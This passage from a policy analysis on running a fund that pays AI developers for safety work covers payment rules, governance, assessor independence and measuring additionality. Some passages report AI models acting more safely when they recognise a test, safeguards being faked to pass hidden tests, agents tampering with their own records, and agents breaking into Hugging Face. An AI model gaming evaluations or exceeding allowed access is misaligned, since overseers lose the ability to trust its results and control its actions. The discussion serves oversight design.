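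An assessor can't rule the problem out just by reading a model's stated reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that what a model has learned about evaluations in training may make it act more safely even if it never mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models' safety scores rose. A developer could do this on purpose, or by accident if its training data included articles about safety tests. This would be a real-life version of the cheap test training in the example above, and the assessor might find no trace of it in the model's answers.

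The assessor can do more with access to the model's internal workings. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that simple detectors can tell from a model's internal activity whether it is in a test-like situation. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A fund that pays for test results should therefore require this access in the contract. It should also compare the results with records of ordinary use, because such adjustments may not work on a model that wasn't deliberately trained to behave this way.

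### A payment rule for the example fund

The fund can combine the four bases so that a developer would have to game all of them at once. Suppose A could build a proper safeguard for $10 million, or spend $1 million training its model to look as if it had one. The fund offers up to $14 million in three parts:

- It refunds 60 percent of the cost, up to $6 million, after auditors have confirmed that the staff and computing power went into the safeguard.
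- It pays $4 million if the model passes a hidden test.
- It pays another $4 million 18 months later, if the safeguard is still in use, passes a new hidden test and has had no serious failure that A concealed.

We assume that a proper safeguard has a 90 percent chance of passing each test. The imitation has a 40 percent chance of passing the first and a 20 percent chance of passing the second, when the assessor has had more time and can study how the model behaved with customers. The table compares this offer with one that pays the full $14 million on the first test alone.

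| Offer | A's expected profit from the proper safeguard | A's expected profit from the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million for one hidden test | $2.6 million | $4.6 million |
| The three-part payment | $3.2 million | $2.0 million |

A does better by faking the safeguard when the fund pays on one test, but by building it under the three-part payment, even though the maximum payment is the same. The refund accounts for much of this difference, because an imitation that costs little earns little. The refund does not stop A from charging for work it would have done anyway, so the fund also needs to estimate what A would have spent without the money.

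The assessor should use each set of hidden questions once, mix in harmless requests, and run the model where A can't read the questions. It should also set a pass mark instead of paying by the point, because small differences are often due to chance. If a model passes 90 percent of 200 questions, the typical random error is about two points, and about three for the difference between two such tests. At $1 million a point, the fund could pay $3 million for a chance difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, warns that many published comparisons between models don't include the analysis needed to rule out chance.

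Expert judgement would play a limited part in this rule. Before the contract starts, a panel would decide whether the safeguard is worth buying and how severe a failure must be to cancel a payment. Later it would examine any incidents and the comparison of the model's capabilities with and without the safeguard. It would have to give written reasons for withholding money and could not award more than the contract allows, so A would gain little by impressing it.

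The delay also reduces the value of the last $4 million to about $3.5 million today, if A could earn 10 percent a year on its money. A much longer wait would give the assessor better evidence, but by then A might have replaced both the model and the safeguard.

The rule also depends on the quality of the tests. If the imitation had a 70 percent chance of passing the first test and a 50 percent chance of passing the second, A would expect to make $4.4 million from it, more than from the real thing. The assessor should therefore build a few imitations before the fund signs anything and count how many pass. If most do, the fund should pay only for audited costs until it has a better test.

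## Governing the fund

Suppose B asks the example fund to pay $20 million for a monitor that catches its AI agents when they tamper with their own records. A's engineers are best placed to judge whether the monitor works, because they have built the most similar system, but they work for B's rival. Before anyone makes a claim, the fund should set out in its charter who decides such cases, because afterwards each developer will favour the rule that suits it.

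### Who appoints the board

| Who appoints the directors | Failure this prevents | Failure it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The contributors | Directors who don't understand frontier AI | Awards that suit the contributors |
| A government | Control by the industry | Political pressure and sudden changes of leadership |
| Outside bodies, such as scientific academies | Control by industry or government | Directors with little knowledge of current models |
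| The existing directors | Outsiders replacing a board that displeases them | A closed group that nobody can remove |

The US government's centre for evaluating AI models shows how unstable government appointments can be. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and a successor left after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

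A mixed board of seven directors would suit the example fund. Scientific academies could appoint four, developers A, B and C could jointly appoint two, and a consumer or civil society group could appoint one. The developers' directors could explain what is technically possible but could not approve a claim by themselves. Directors should serve fixed terms so that a contributor can't remove one after an unwelcome decision. The charter should also name a replacement administrator, because an industry body took over the AI Safety Fund when the fund's independent manager closed.

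### Whether contributors vote

Contributors may want to vote on each award to make sure the fund doesn't waste their money, but their interests could distort that vote in either direction. Suppose the fund will eventually return unspent money to three contributors, A, B and C, in equal shares. Paying B $20 million then costs A about $6.7 million, so A has a reason to reject even a good claim from B.

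A and B could also agree to approve each other's claims. They hold two of the three votes, so each would collect $20 million while its share of the pool fell by $13.3 million, a net gain of $6.7 million. C would lose $13.3 million, and the fund might have bought nothing useful. Weighting votes by contribution would not help, because a developer that gave more than half the money would control every award.

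Contributors should vote only once, before they pay, on the fund's purpose and the kinds of work it may support. They should have no vote on individual awards or on the choice of assessors. Unspent money should go to outside research instead of back to the contributors, so that a developer saves nothing by rejecting a competitor's claim. The developer would still gain commercially if the competitor looked unsafe, which is a reason to keep contributors out of these decisions altogether.

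### Competition law

Joint decisions also create a legal risk, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four concerns about joint safety work under US law. Each could arise in the example fund:

- **Output restrictions:** A, B and C agree to delay their next models, so customers have to wait.
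- **Price fixing:** They agree how much to raise prices to cover their contributions.
- **Market allocation:** They divide safety topics between them, then start to divide customers in the same way.
- **Sharing sensitive information:** B's claim shows A when B plans to release a model and what it costs to run.

Jointly funding published research carries much less risk than a joint delay, because it doesn't deprive customers of anything. The European Union recognises in its rules that joint research can benefit consumers, especially when the partners have complementary skills. In guidelines from 2000, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission also acknowledged the benefits of cooperation between competitors, but those guidelines applied only until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead argues that the possibility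 of legal action may deter companies even if their fears are unfounded.

Felstead suggests official guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. These could create safe harbours, which protect companies whose cooperation meets set conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires US courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. If the partners notify the authorities and later lose a lawsuit, they owe actual damages rather than three times that amount.

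The charter can reduce the risk further. The fund's staff should choose the projects, publish the results for everyone and let other developers join on equal terms. Developers should give release dates and costs only to the administrator. However, Felstead notes that direct dealings between developers allow a deeper exchange of expertise than an intermediary does. The separation also can't make an unlawful agreement lawful, so the fund should ask the authorities for a written opinion before it pays for the $180 million joint delay.

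### Who assesses claims

There are good reasons to involve developers in assessment. A's engineers know how monitors like B's tend to fail, and may know of faults that no outsider has seen. Developers also control access to their models, and an assessor without that access can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. And outside expertise is scarce. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers.

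But A can contribute its knowledge without deciding the claim. Outsiders have tested systems like B's monitor. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their AI agents. The test depended on access that OpenAI chose to give, whereas the example fund's contracts would require developers to give access.

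To assess B's claim, the fund could appoint two independent assessors and ask A's engineers to suggest attacks on the monitor. An attack that gets past the monitor is good evidence whatever A's motives were, but A's opinion that the monitor is unsound is much weaker evidence because A gains if B fails. A's engineers should not see B's code or the results of other attacks, and B should be able to answer any argument they make.

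A government assessor would be independent of all three developers but might lack the resources. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

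SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to Li's article in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation* (2026). Its planners have not decided who can join or whether SAFA will test models itself. Some people in the industry fear that it will shut out competitors, particularly developers of openly available models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

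The example fund could treat SAFA's accreditation as one sign of competence but should not require it, because the developers behind SAFA could then influence who was allowed to assess them. The same concern applies to a committee that the companies have promised the White House. It will oversee the teams that check their models and is due to meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports. How well it checks developers will depend on who appoints its members.

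### Who pays the assessors

If B hires the assessor, B gets $20 million for a favourable report, and the assessor may lose a client by writing a harsh one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically bias auditors towards conclusions that suit management. This bias doesn't require fraud. For example, if B's monitor misses one attack in ten, an assessor who wants B's next contract may decide that the missed attack was unrealistic.

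Koivula and Tlaie's main example is Enron, the American company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. One scandal can't show how common such bias is, so the wider research is better evidence. AI assessors may be even more vulnerable to this bias than accountants, because they have fewer possible clients and less settled standards.

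Other ties can affect an assessor's judgement. Some assessors own shares in a developer they used to work for, and others may hope to work for one later. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between a developer and an auditor.

#### A common fund for assessment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so its contribution would grow as its spending rose. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies.

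The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and supply the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need good security and experience of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. They would also need a protected way to report interference, and the fund would penalise companies that retaliated. An assessor that worked with only one developer would have to hand over to another assessor after a set period.

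This plan would stop B from choosing or dismissing its own assessor. But assessors would still depend on the industry, because developers could all stop contributing if they disliked the results. The example fund could avoid this by setting aside 5 percent of its money, or $15 million, for assessment at the start. B's claim might cost $500,000 to assess, so the reserve would cover 30 such claims.

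#### How evaluators handle company money

Organisations that study or evaluate AI already follow different rules about taking money from AI developers. METR, which tests models and works with developers to investigate incidents, has the strictest. It has not accepted funding from AI companies for any of its work, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September 2026 about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that testimony is more credible because OpenAI doesn't pay METR.

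AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI auditing, accepts credits for using AI models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It also takes donations from some of their non-executive employees. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage says that no donor provides most of its money and that five AI companies have offered credits.

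FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* allows paid work for AI developers within a limit. Epoch AI's *Support us* says most of the group's money comes from grants and donations, though it also has contracts with AI companies. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies that donate can't earmark their main contributions.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Remaining concern |
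|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but significant free use of models | Companies could withdraw the free use |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers, but credits for using models | Employee donors may own shares in their company |
| FAR.AI | Market-rate fees from AI developers, up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue | A large contract may still matter to it |
| Epoch AI | Some contracts, including with Google | Depends on the size of each contract |
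| Partnership on AI | Gifts without a set purpose | Companies can decline to give again |

Refusing developers' money makes it harder to compete for staff. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that assessing developers' increasingly complex arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR has still found other donors, raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The much smaller AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target when it launched in January, according to Kahn.

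A well-known evaluator can therefore operate without company fees, at least while donors are generous. New evaluators may not be able to, and the example fund could help them by paying for assessments and model use.

### Paying for faults or for vigilance

Paying a fund's assessors a bonus for every false claim they expose can backfire, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open*. Their model extends Han and colleagues' earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. Private overseers first decide whether to invest in good detection tools. Developers see that decision and then choose whether to be careful.

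The paper compares two ways for a government to pay these overseers. With a bounty, the government pays an overseer only for catching an unsafe developer. With a "vigilant incentive", it pays the overseer in advance and takes the money back if the overseer misses one.

With the paper's main values converted into dollars, good tools cost $1 million and let an overseer catch an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time. An overseer without them catches nobody. The payment is $1.2 million. The table shows the overseer's profit in millions of dollars.

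| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Paid in advance, good tools | Paid in advance, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the overseer has good tools | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because they pay overseers for catching developers who cut corners, and good tools deter developers from doing so. An overseer that buys the tools therefore loses $1 million. Overseers learn not to buy them, and developers go back to cutting corners. Paying overseers in advance rewards deterrence, so an overseer with good tools earns $200,000 even when it catches nobody.

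In Bova and colleagues' simulations, many but not all overseers then invest in good tools. Once developers are careful out of habit, an overseer can earn $1.2 million by giving up its tools, and unsafe behaviour may return. A payment above about $2.8 million would make the tools worthwhile even against developers that are always unsafe. Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments unless the harm to outsiders is large, because closer oversight would also slow companies when the risk is low.

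Withdrawing payment works only if somebody discovers what the overseer missed. If the government finds half of the misses, an overseer without tools keeps $600,000 on average, more than the $200,000 it would earn with tools. The payment would have to exceed $2 million for the overseer to choose the tools. The fund could increase the chance of discovery by giving assessors some fake safeguards to judge, without telling them which are fake.

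In the model, overseers also never accuse a careful developer by mistake. In practice, an assessor that loses money only for missing faults could protect itself by rejecting every claim. The example fund should therefore pay the same fee for approval and rejection. It could put the whole fee in a separate account, release half when the assessor submits its report, and hold the rest for 18 months. The assessor would forfeit the second half if it carelessly approved a bad monitor or rejected a good one.

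### What the fund publishes

Publishing every detail of B's monitor would help people defeat it and would reveal B's commercial secrets. But if the fund published nothing, B could advertise a successful claim and hide a failed one, and nobody could tell whether the assessors were lenient.

Confidentiality agreements can have the same effect. FAR.AI says they often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, though it never signs one that would limit what it can say about publicly available models. Governments can also stop publishing findings, as the US centre did with its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

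METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. This compromise protects the wording of the conclusions, but a company could still hold back the evidence that would make a damaging conclusion convincing.

The example fund could publish a short report on every claim within 90 days of the decision. The report would state the amount, the tests, the result, the reasons and the assessors' financial ties. B could ask the fund to remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but the board would decide whether to remove them and would mark each omission. The board would see the full report, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for audits. If B withdrew its claim after testing had begun, the fund would still publish the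 results, so that a developer couldn't hide a failure by withdrawing.

### How the fund settles disputes

B needs a way to challenge a mistaken rejection. The board could hear the appeal, but it appointed the assessors and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A court would be independent, but slow and expensive. A panel of outside experts is a reasonable compromise, and courts would remain available for claims that the fund broke its contract.

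The fund should limit appeals, because each new attempt gives a bad claim another chance to pass. If a worthless monitor has an independent 20 percent chance of passing each assessment, it has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

B should first see a draft report and have two weeks to correct factual errors. It could then appeal once, and only by identifying a specific mistake, such as a test the assessors ran on the wrong version of its model. A and C should be able to appeal an approval on the same terms, since they may notice faults the assessors missed. Whoever appeals and loses should pay the panel's costs, so that A can't delay B's payment for free.

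An appeal corrects one decision, but it may not reveal that an assessor is usually too lenient. To catch such assessors, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the nonprofit that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Until such a body exists, the example fund could have a second team repeat one in ten assessments, without telling the first team which ones.

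### How the fund protects promised money

A contributor may go bankrupt, as FTX did, or change its mind. It may threaten to leave after the fund rejects one of its claims. If A, B and C pay in three yearly instalments and A leaves after the first, the fund loses $66.7 million.

| Arrangement | If a contributor goes bankrupt | If a contributor changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Informal yearly pledge | The fund loses future payments | The fund loses future payments |
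| Binding contract | The fund has to compete with other creditors | The fund can sue, but may wait years |
| Bank guarantee | The bank pays | The bank pays |
| Full payment into a separate account at the start | The money is mostly safe | The money is safe |

Full payment at the start also removes A's power to threaten the board. However, if a contributor goes bankrupt, its creditors can sometimes recover money that it gave away shortly before it failed. A bank guarantee covers future payments without tying up the contributors' cash, but banks charge for it. Either way, the contributors should promise cash instead of their own shares.

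The fund should also make sure it can keep its promises. When it accepts B's claim for assessment, it should move $20 million into a separate account that it can't use for other awards. If B earns the money in stages, the later payments stay in the account until they are due. If the fund closes before then, a successor named in the charter should take over the account and the duty to judge B's claim.

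## Checking what the money added

If B builds the monitor that the fund paid for, the assessors can check whether it works, but not whether B would have built it anyway. A payment's additionality is the safety work that would not have existed without it. The European Commission's *Common methodology for State aid evaluation* (2014) applies a similar test to public subsidies, based on whether the aid caused the recipient to act differently. Nobody can observe what B would have done without the money, so the fund has to estimate it from B's earlier plans or from the behaviour of developers the fund didn't pay.

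### How a payment can add nothing

The simplest way for a fund to fail is to pay for work that a developer had already planned. The developer does the work, takes the money and spends what it saved on something else.

Displacement is harder to see, because the funded work is new. Suppose B hadn't planned the monitor but, once the $20 million arrives, cuts $8 million from its own research on deception. An audit of the monitor would find nothing wrong, even though the payment has added only $12 million of safety work. A grant to outsiders can also cause displacement. B might drop a project because a university now has money for it, or lose researchers to the university.

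Developers may also take more risk because the funded work makes them feel safer, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose the monitor halves the chance of a serious incident for every million tasks that B's agents do unsupervised. If B then allows twice as many unsupervised tasks, the expected number of incidents stays the same, and if it allows three times as many, the number rises by half. When a safeguard removes a share *f* of the danger per task, increasing use by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) cancels the reduction in expected incidents. For a safeguard that removes 20 percent of the danger, that is 25 percent more use.

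*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies this effect in a race between two states. Each state can wait, deploy a cautious version of a new technology, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. Safety research makes every version less dangerous, but it also makes the riskier ones more tempting, so total risk can rise. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, since they would have deployed the riskier versions anyway.

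If the same holds for companies, risk compensation is most worrying when a developer is still holding something back. But it may not cancel the whole benefit. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing into safety still made a catastrophe less likely, although nothing stopped them from racing faster. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, they gain as much from speeding up as they did before signing, so a fund can't count on the accord's audits to prevent risk compensation.

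### Refunding part of a safety budget

Suppose the example fund offers to repay 20 percent of everything A, B and C spend on safety in a year. They claim $500 million in spending, so the fund pays $100 million, a third of its money. The table compares this with a refund only on spending above a $420 million baseline. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| What the claims contain | Amount claimed | Refund on all spending | Refund above the baseline |
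|---|---|---|---|
| Work planned anyway | 420 | 84 | 0 |
| Relabelled work | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| New work | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 16 |

Each dollar buys 50 cents of new work under the plain refund and about $3.13 under the baseline rule. Tax credits for research and development (R&D) show the same pattern. According to the slides *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*, credits that cover only increases in spending produce more new research for the money than credits that cover all spending.

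The saving depends on developers still doing the new work. Those that compare only costs and benefits should still do it, because an extra dollar of safety spending earns them 20 cents under either rule. But a developer that is short of cash might have used its share of the other $84 million to pay for the new work.

It also depends on a baseline that developers haven't manipulated. If A, B and C learn in advance that the fund will use this year's spending as the baseline, they can postpone $40 million of planned work until next year. The baseline then falls to $380 million, next year's claims rise to $540 million, and the fund pays $32 million for the same new work. Updating the baseline every year creates another problem, because an extra dollar spent now would earn 20 cents this year but raise next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's payment by 20 cents. The developer would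 gain only the use of that 20 cents for a year.

A fixed baseline is no better for companies growing this fast. With a fixed baseline of $420 million, the fund would pay the developers $84 million for doubling their safety spending to $840 million next year, even if they had always planned to do it. The fund should therefore set a baseline for each of the three years, using plans the developers made before they knew about the refund.

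Even with a perfect baseline, a 20 percent refund can only change decisions about projects that return between 80 cents and a dollar to the developer for each dollar spent. The $200 million safety measure in the earlier example saved A $80 million, so A would have needed a refund of more than 60 percent to make the measure worthwhile. Projects that greatly benefit the public but return little to the developer need a separate payment.

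### What research tax credits have bought

Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on refunds of this kind in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* They combined company surveys with tax records from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021. Companies that do more research often get a different rate of relief, which could make the credit look more or less effective than it is. To avoid this, they measured how changes in the tax rules alone would have affected each company's cost of research if its spending had stayed the same.

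On average, a dollar of tax relief went with about 60 cents of extra research, close to the 50 cents in the example. The result for a particular group of companies depends on how strongly they respond to price:

extra research per dollar of relief = *ε* / (1 − *s*(1 − *ε*))

where *s* is the rate of relief and *ε* is the percentage by which research grows when its cost to the company falls by 1 percent. At a 20 percent rate, an *ε* of 2 gives $1.67 and an *ε* of 0.5 gives 56 cents. For companies that were both large and research-intensive, Appelt and colleagues estimated an *ε* of essentially zero.

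An analysis in VoxEU also found that large companies responded less to support. Each euro of support produced over 1.4 euros of research in companies with fewer than 50 employees, 1 euro in those with 50 to 249, and about 0.4 euros in larger ones.

Access to money explains at least part of the difference. A small company may have a good project and no way to finance it, because a bank can't seize a scientist's knowledge if the loan isn't repaid. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared British companies on either side of a size limit for more generous tax relief. It found large increases in research and patents, but companies short of finance accounted for most of the effect.

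Frontier developers are large and do a lot of research, so the estimate of zero is a better guide to them than the estimate of 60 cents. But they differ from the companies in these studies in two ways. They are young and depend on investors, and Appelt and colleagues found that younger companies responded more strongly. They can also raise safety spending without raising their total research budget, by moving people and computing from other projects. That makes a real response more likely than the estimate of zero suggests, but it also makes relabelling easier.

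Appelt and colleagues found that relief raised spending on research equipment and buildings by a similar amount in companies of every size, but raised spending on wages and materials mainly in smaller ones. VoxEU reports that outsourced research also rose in companies of every size. A fund might therefore get more new work from A by paying for computing or outside testers than by paying part of the salaries of A's researchers. Outside testers seem the better choice, since A could later use the computing to build a more capable model.

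#### How much of the spending was real

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured relabelling in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Before 2008, a Chinese company that reported spending more than 5 percent of its sales on research could qualify for a tax rate of 15 percent instead of 33 percent. Many companies reported just enough to qualify. Chinese accounts list research as a type of administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same threshold, so some companies had evidently reported ordinary costs as research. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled.

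At that rate, the example's $500 million in claims would include $121 million of relabelled work, not $30 million. British figures are lower, even though they count every kind of error and fraud. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reports that the share of research tax relief lost to error and fraud fell from 17.6 percent to 9.9 percent in a year as the tax authority tightened its checks. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* puts the 2022–23 loss at 14.7 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.3 percent in the other main scheme, which larger companies mostly use. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on the tax authority's accounts for the year to March 2026 because of fraud and error in these reliefs.

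A fund with three claimants can examine each one more closely than a tax authority can. Chen and colleagues point out that a credit open to everyone spreads inspectors over many companies, and that closer examination makes relabelling harder. But the line between safety work and other AI research is much less clear than the line between research and office costs, so the fund should also copy their method of comparing spending across categories. If A's safety payroll rises by $10 million in the same quarter that its product reliability payroll falls by $10 million, A has probably relabelled existing staff. The auditors can see this only if the contract also gives them A's budgets outside safety.

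### Whether public grants displace private money

Tax credits reward whatever research a company chooses. Grants and contracts pay for particular projects, so they are closer to what the example fund would do.

The most encouraging study is *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), which used data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may fund research in industries that are about to expand anyway, which would make the grants look effective. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at changes in national defence spending, which depend mostly on wars and politics but affect some industries, such as aerospace, far more than others. A 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in research that companies paid for themselves. They estimate that the $3.0 billion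 the US government spent on defence research in aerospace in 2002 brought in another $1.9 billion of private money.

Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money attracts private money when it covers large fixed costs, such as a laboratory that a company can also use for its own projects. A secure facility for testing dangerous models might attract private spending on safety in the same way. Moretti and colleagues expect public money to displace private money when the supply of specialised engineers can't grow, because the government and the companies then compete for the same people. AI safety is short of researchers, so the aerospace result is probably too optimistic for it, at least until more people have trained in the field.

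Results from studies of individual grant programmes depend heavily on who got the money. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compared companies whose proposals scored above and below the funding threshold of a programme in northern Italy. Small companies raised their investment by about as much as they received, but the paper found no additional investment by larger ones.

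Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, made a similar comparison using the rankings of small companies that applied for US energy research grants from 1995 to 2013 (Department of Energy, 2019). A first grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. The second grant, about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. Howell's later review for NBER, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, attributes part of the difference to who applied. Almost 40 percent of the companies that won the first grant didn't apply for the second, and those with venture capital were especially likely not to. Among larger companies that won many awards, the grants seemed to displace private investment.

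A, B and C are more like the frequent winners than the small newcomers, so payments to them will probably add less than the average in these studies. Grants to small nonprofits and university teams are more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen.

Even when a developer would have paid for the same university research, the source of the money may affect who can use the results. NBER describes a study of 22 American universities, which found that researchers who lost federal funding published less but were twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. This was partly because private funding had replaced federal funding, and private funders often claim rights to the results in their contracts. A fund could therefore add something by keeping research open, even if it didn't lead to more of it.

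### Tests that work with a few developers

The studies above compared hundreds or thousands of companies. A reward fund might have three to six to compare, which rules out most of the studies' methods and weakens the rest.

#### Plans made before the award

The fund can ask each developer for the budgets, hiring plans and computing allocations it had approved before anyone proposed the payment, and have an auditor keep copies. If B's plan already included the monitor, the fund shouldn't pay for it. This test works even with a single developer. It can reveal planned work and much of the relabelling, and comparing the whole safety budget with the plan can reveal displacement. It can't reveal a plan that B kept off paper because it hoped for a payment. A list of B's publications can't replace these records. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some research may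 stay unpublished for good reasons, such as to avoid telling attackers how a defence works.

Plans are more useful for determining whether one project is new than for measuring a change in total spending. Suppose A, B and C each plan to spend $140 million on safety, and each typically spends 15 percent, or $21 million, more or less than planned. If the three errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about $36 million. Chance alone would then push the total over plan by at least $50 million, the amount of new work in the refund example, about 8 percent of the time. With six such developers and twice as much new work, the chance of an excess as large as the new work falls to about 3 percent. But the errors would not be independent, because one serious incident could make every developer spend more.

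#### Applicants that narrowly missed out

The Italian and American studies assumed that applicants just above and just below the cut-off were alike, apart from the money. With three to six developers, there may be only one on each side, and a difference between the two could have many causes besides the money.

The fund could instead compare projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. If developers submit 60 projects and the fund pays for the best 30, it can compare those ranked 26 to 30 with those ranked 31 to 35. Suppose all five funded projects went ahead, but only two of the five unfunded ones did. If the money made no difference, a gap this large in the fund's favour would still occur about 8 percent of the time, so the method can detect only a very large effect. It suits research funds better, because they turn down many more applicants with similar scores.

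#### Choosing partly by lot

Assessors can usually identify the best and worst proposals, but their ranking of those in the middle is partly guesswork. The fund could pay for the best, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest. The funded and unfunded projects in the draw would then be alike on average.

Say the fund picks 20 of 40 borderline projects by lottery and pays $1 million for each one that goes ahead. Eighteen of the winners go ahead, and so do 12 of the 20 losers. The payments have apparently added six projects for $18 million, or $3 million each. But the money may have raised the share of projects that went ahead by as little as 5 percentage points or as much as 55.

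This comparison can also mislead if A moves engineers from the losing projects to the winning ones. The winners will then do better and the losers worse, so the payment will look effective even if A does no more safety work in total. The fund would also need to check A's total safety budget.

Choosing which developers to pay by lottery avoids this problem, but there are too few developers for the comparison to be reliable. The middle column below shows how often every paid developer would raise its safety spending by more than any unpaid developer did, even if the payments had no effect.

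| Developers | Some paid, chosen by lot | All paid, starting in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 percent (one paid) | 17 percent |
| 4 | 17 percent (two paid) | 4 percent |
| 5 | 10 percent (two paid) | 0.8 percent |
| 6 | 5 percent (three paid) | 0.1 percent |

Researchers often want this figure to be 5 percent or less before they rule out luck. With six developers, a lottery between whole companies can barely reach 5 percent, and only if the result is perfect.

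#### Starting payments at different times

The right-hand column is for a fund that pays every developer but draws lots for the order. A might start in January, B in July and C the following January. If each developer's safety spending jumps when its own payments begin, the payments are the most likely cause. The figures show how often the jumps would match the order of payment by chance. Three developers are too few for firm evidence, but the test becomes useful with four. Staggering the payments also helps separate their effect from events that affect every developer at once.

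The effect has to appear before the next developer starts. Appelt and colleagues found that large companies were slower to adjust their research spending, so six months may be too short. B could also postpone planned work until its payments begin, and the resulting jump in spending would look like an effect of the money, so the fund should also compare each developer's spending with its earlier plans. A fund can't stagger payments for a joint delay, because the delay only works if all the developers start together.

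#### Signs of extra risk

None of these tests reveals risk compensation unless the fund also records what developers do with their models. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the fund has to track developers' decisions, such as how long they test a model before release, what their agents may do without approval, and how much computing power goes to their riskiest research.

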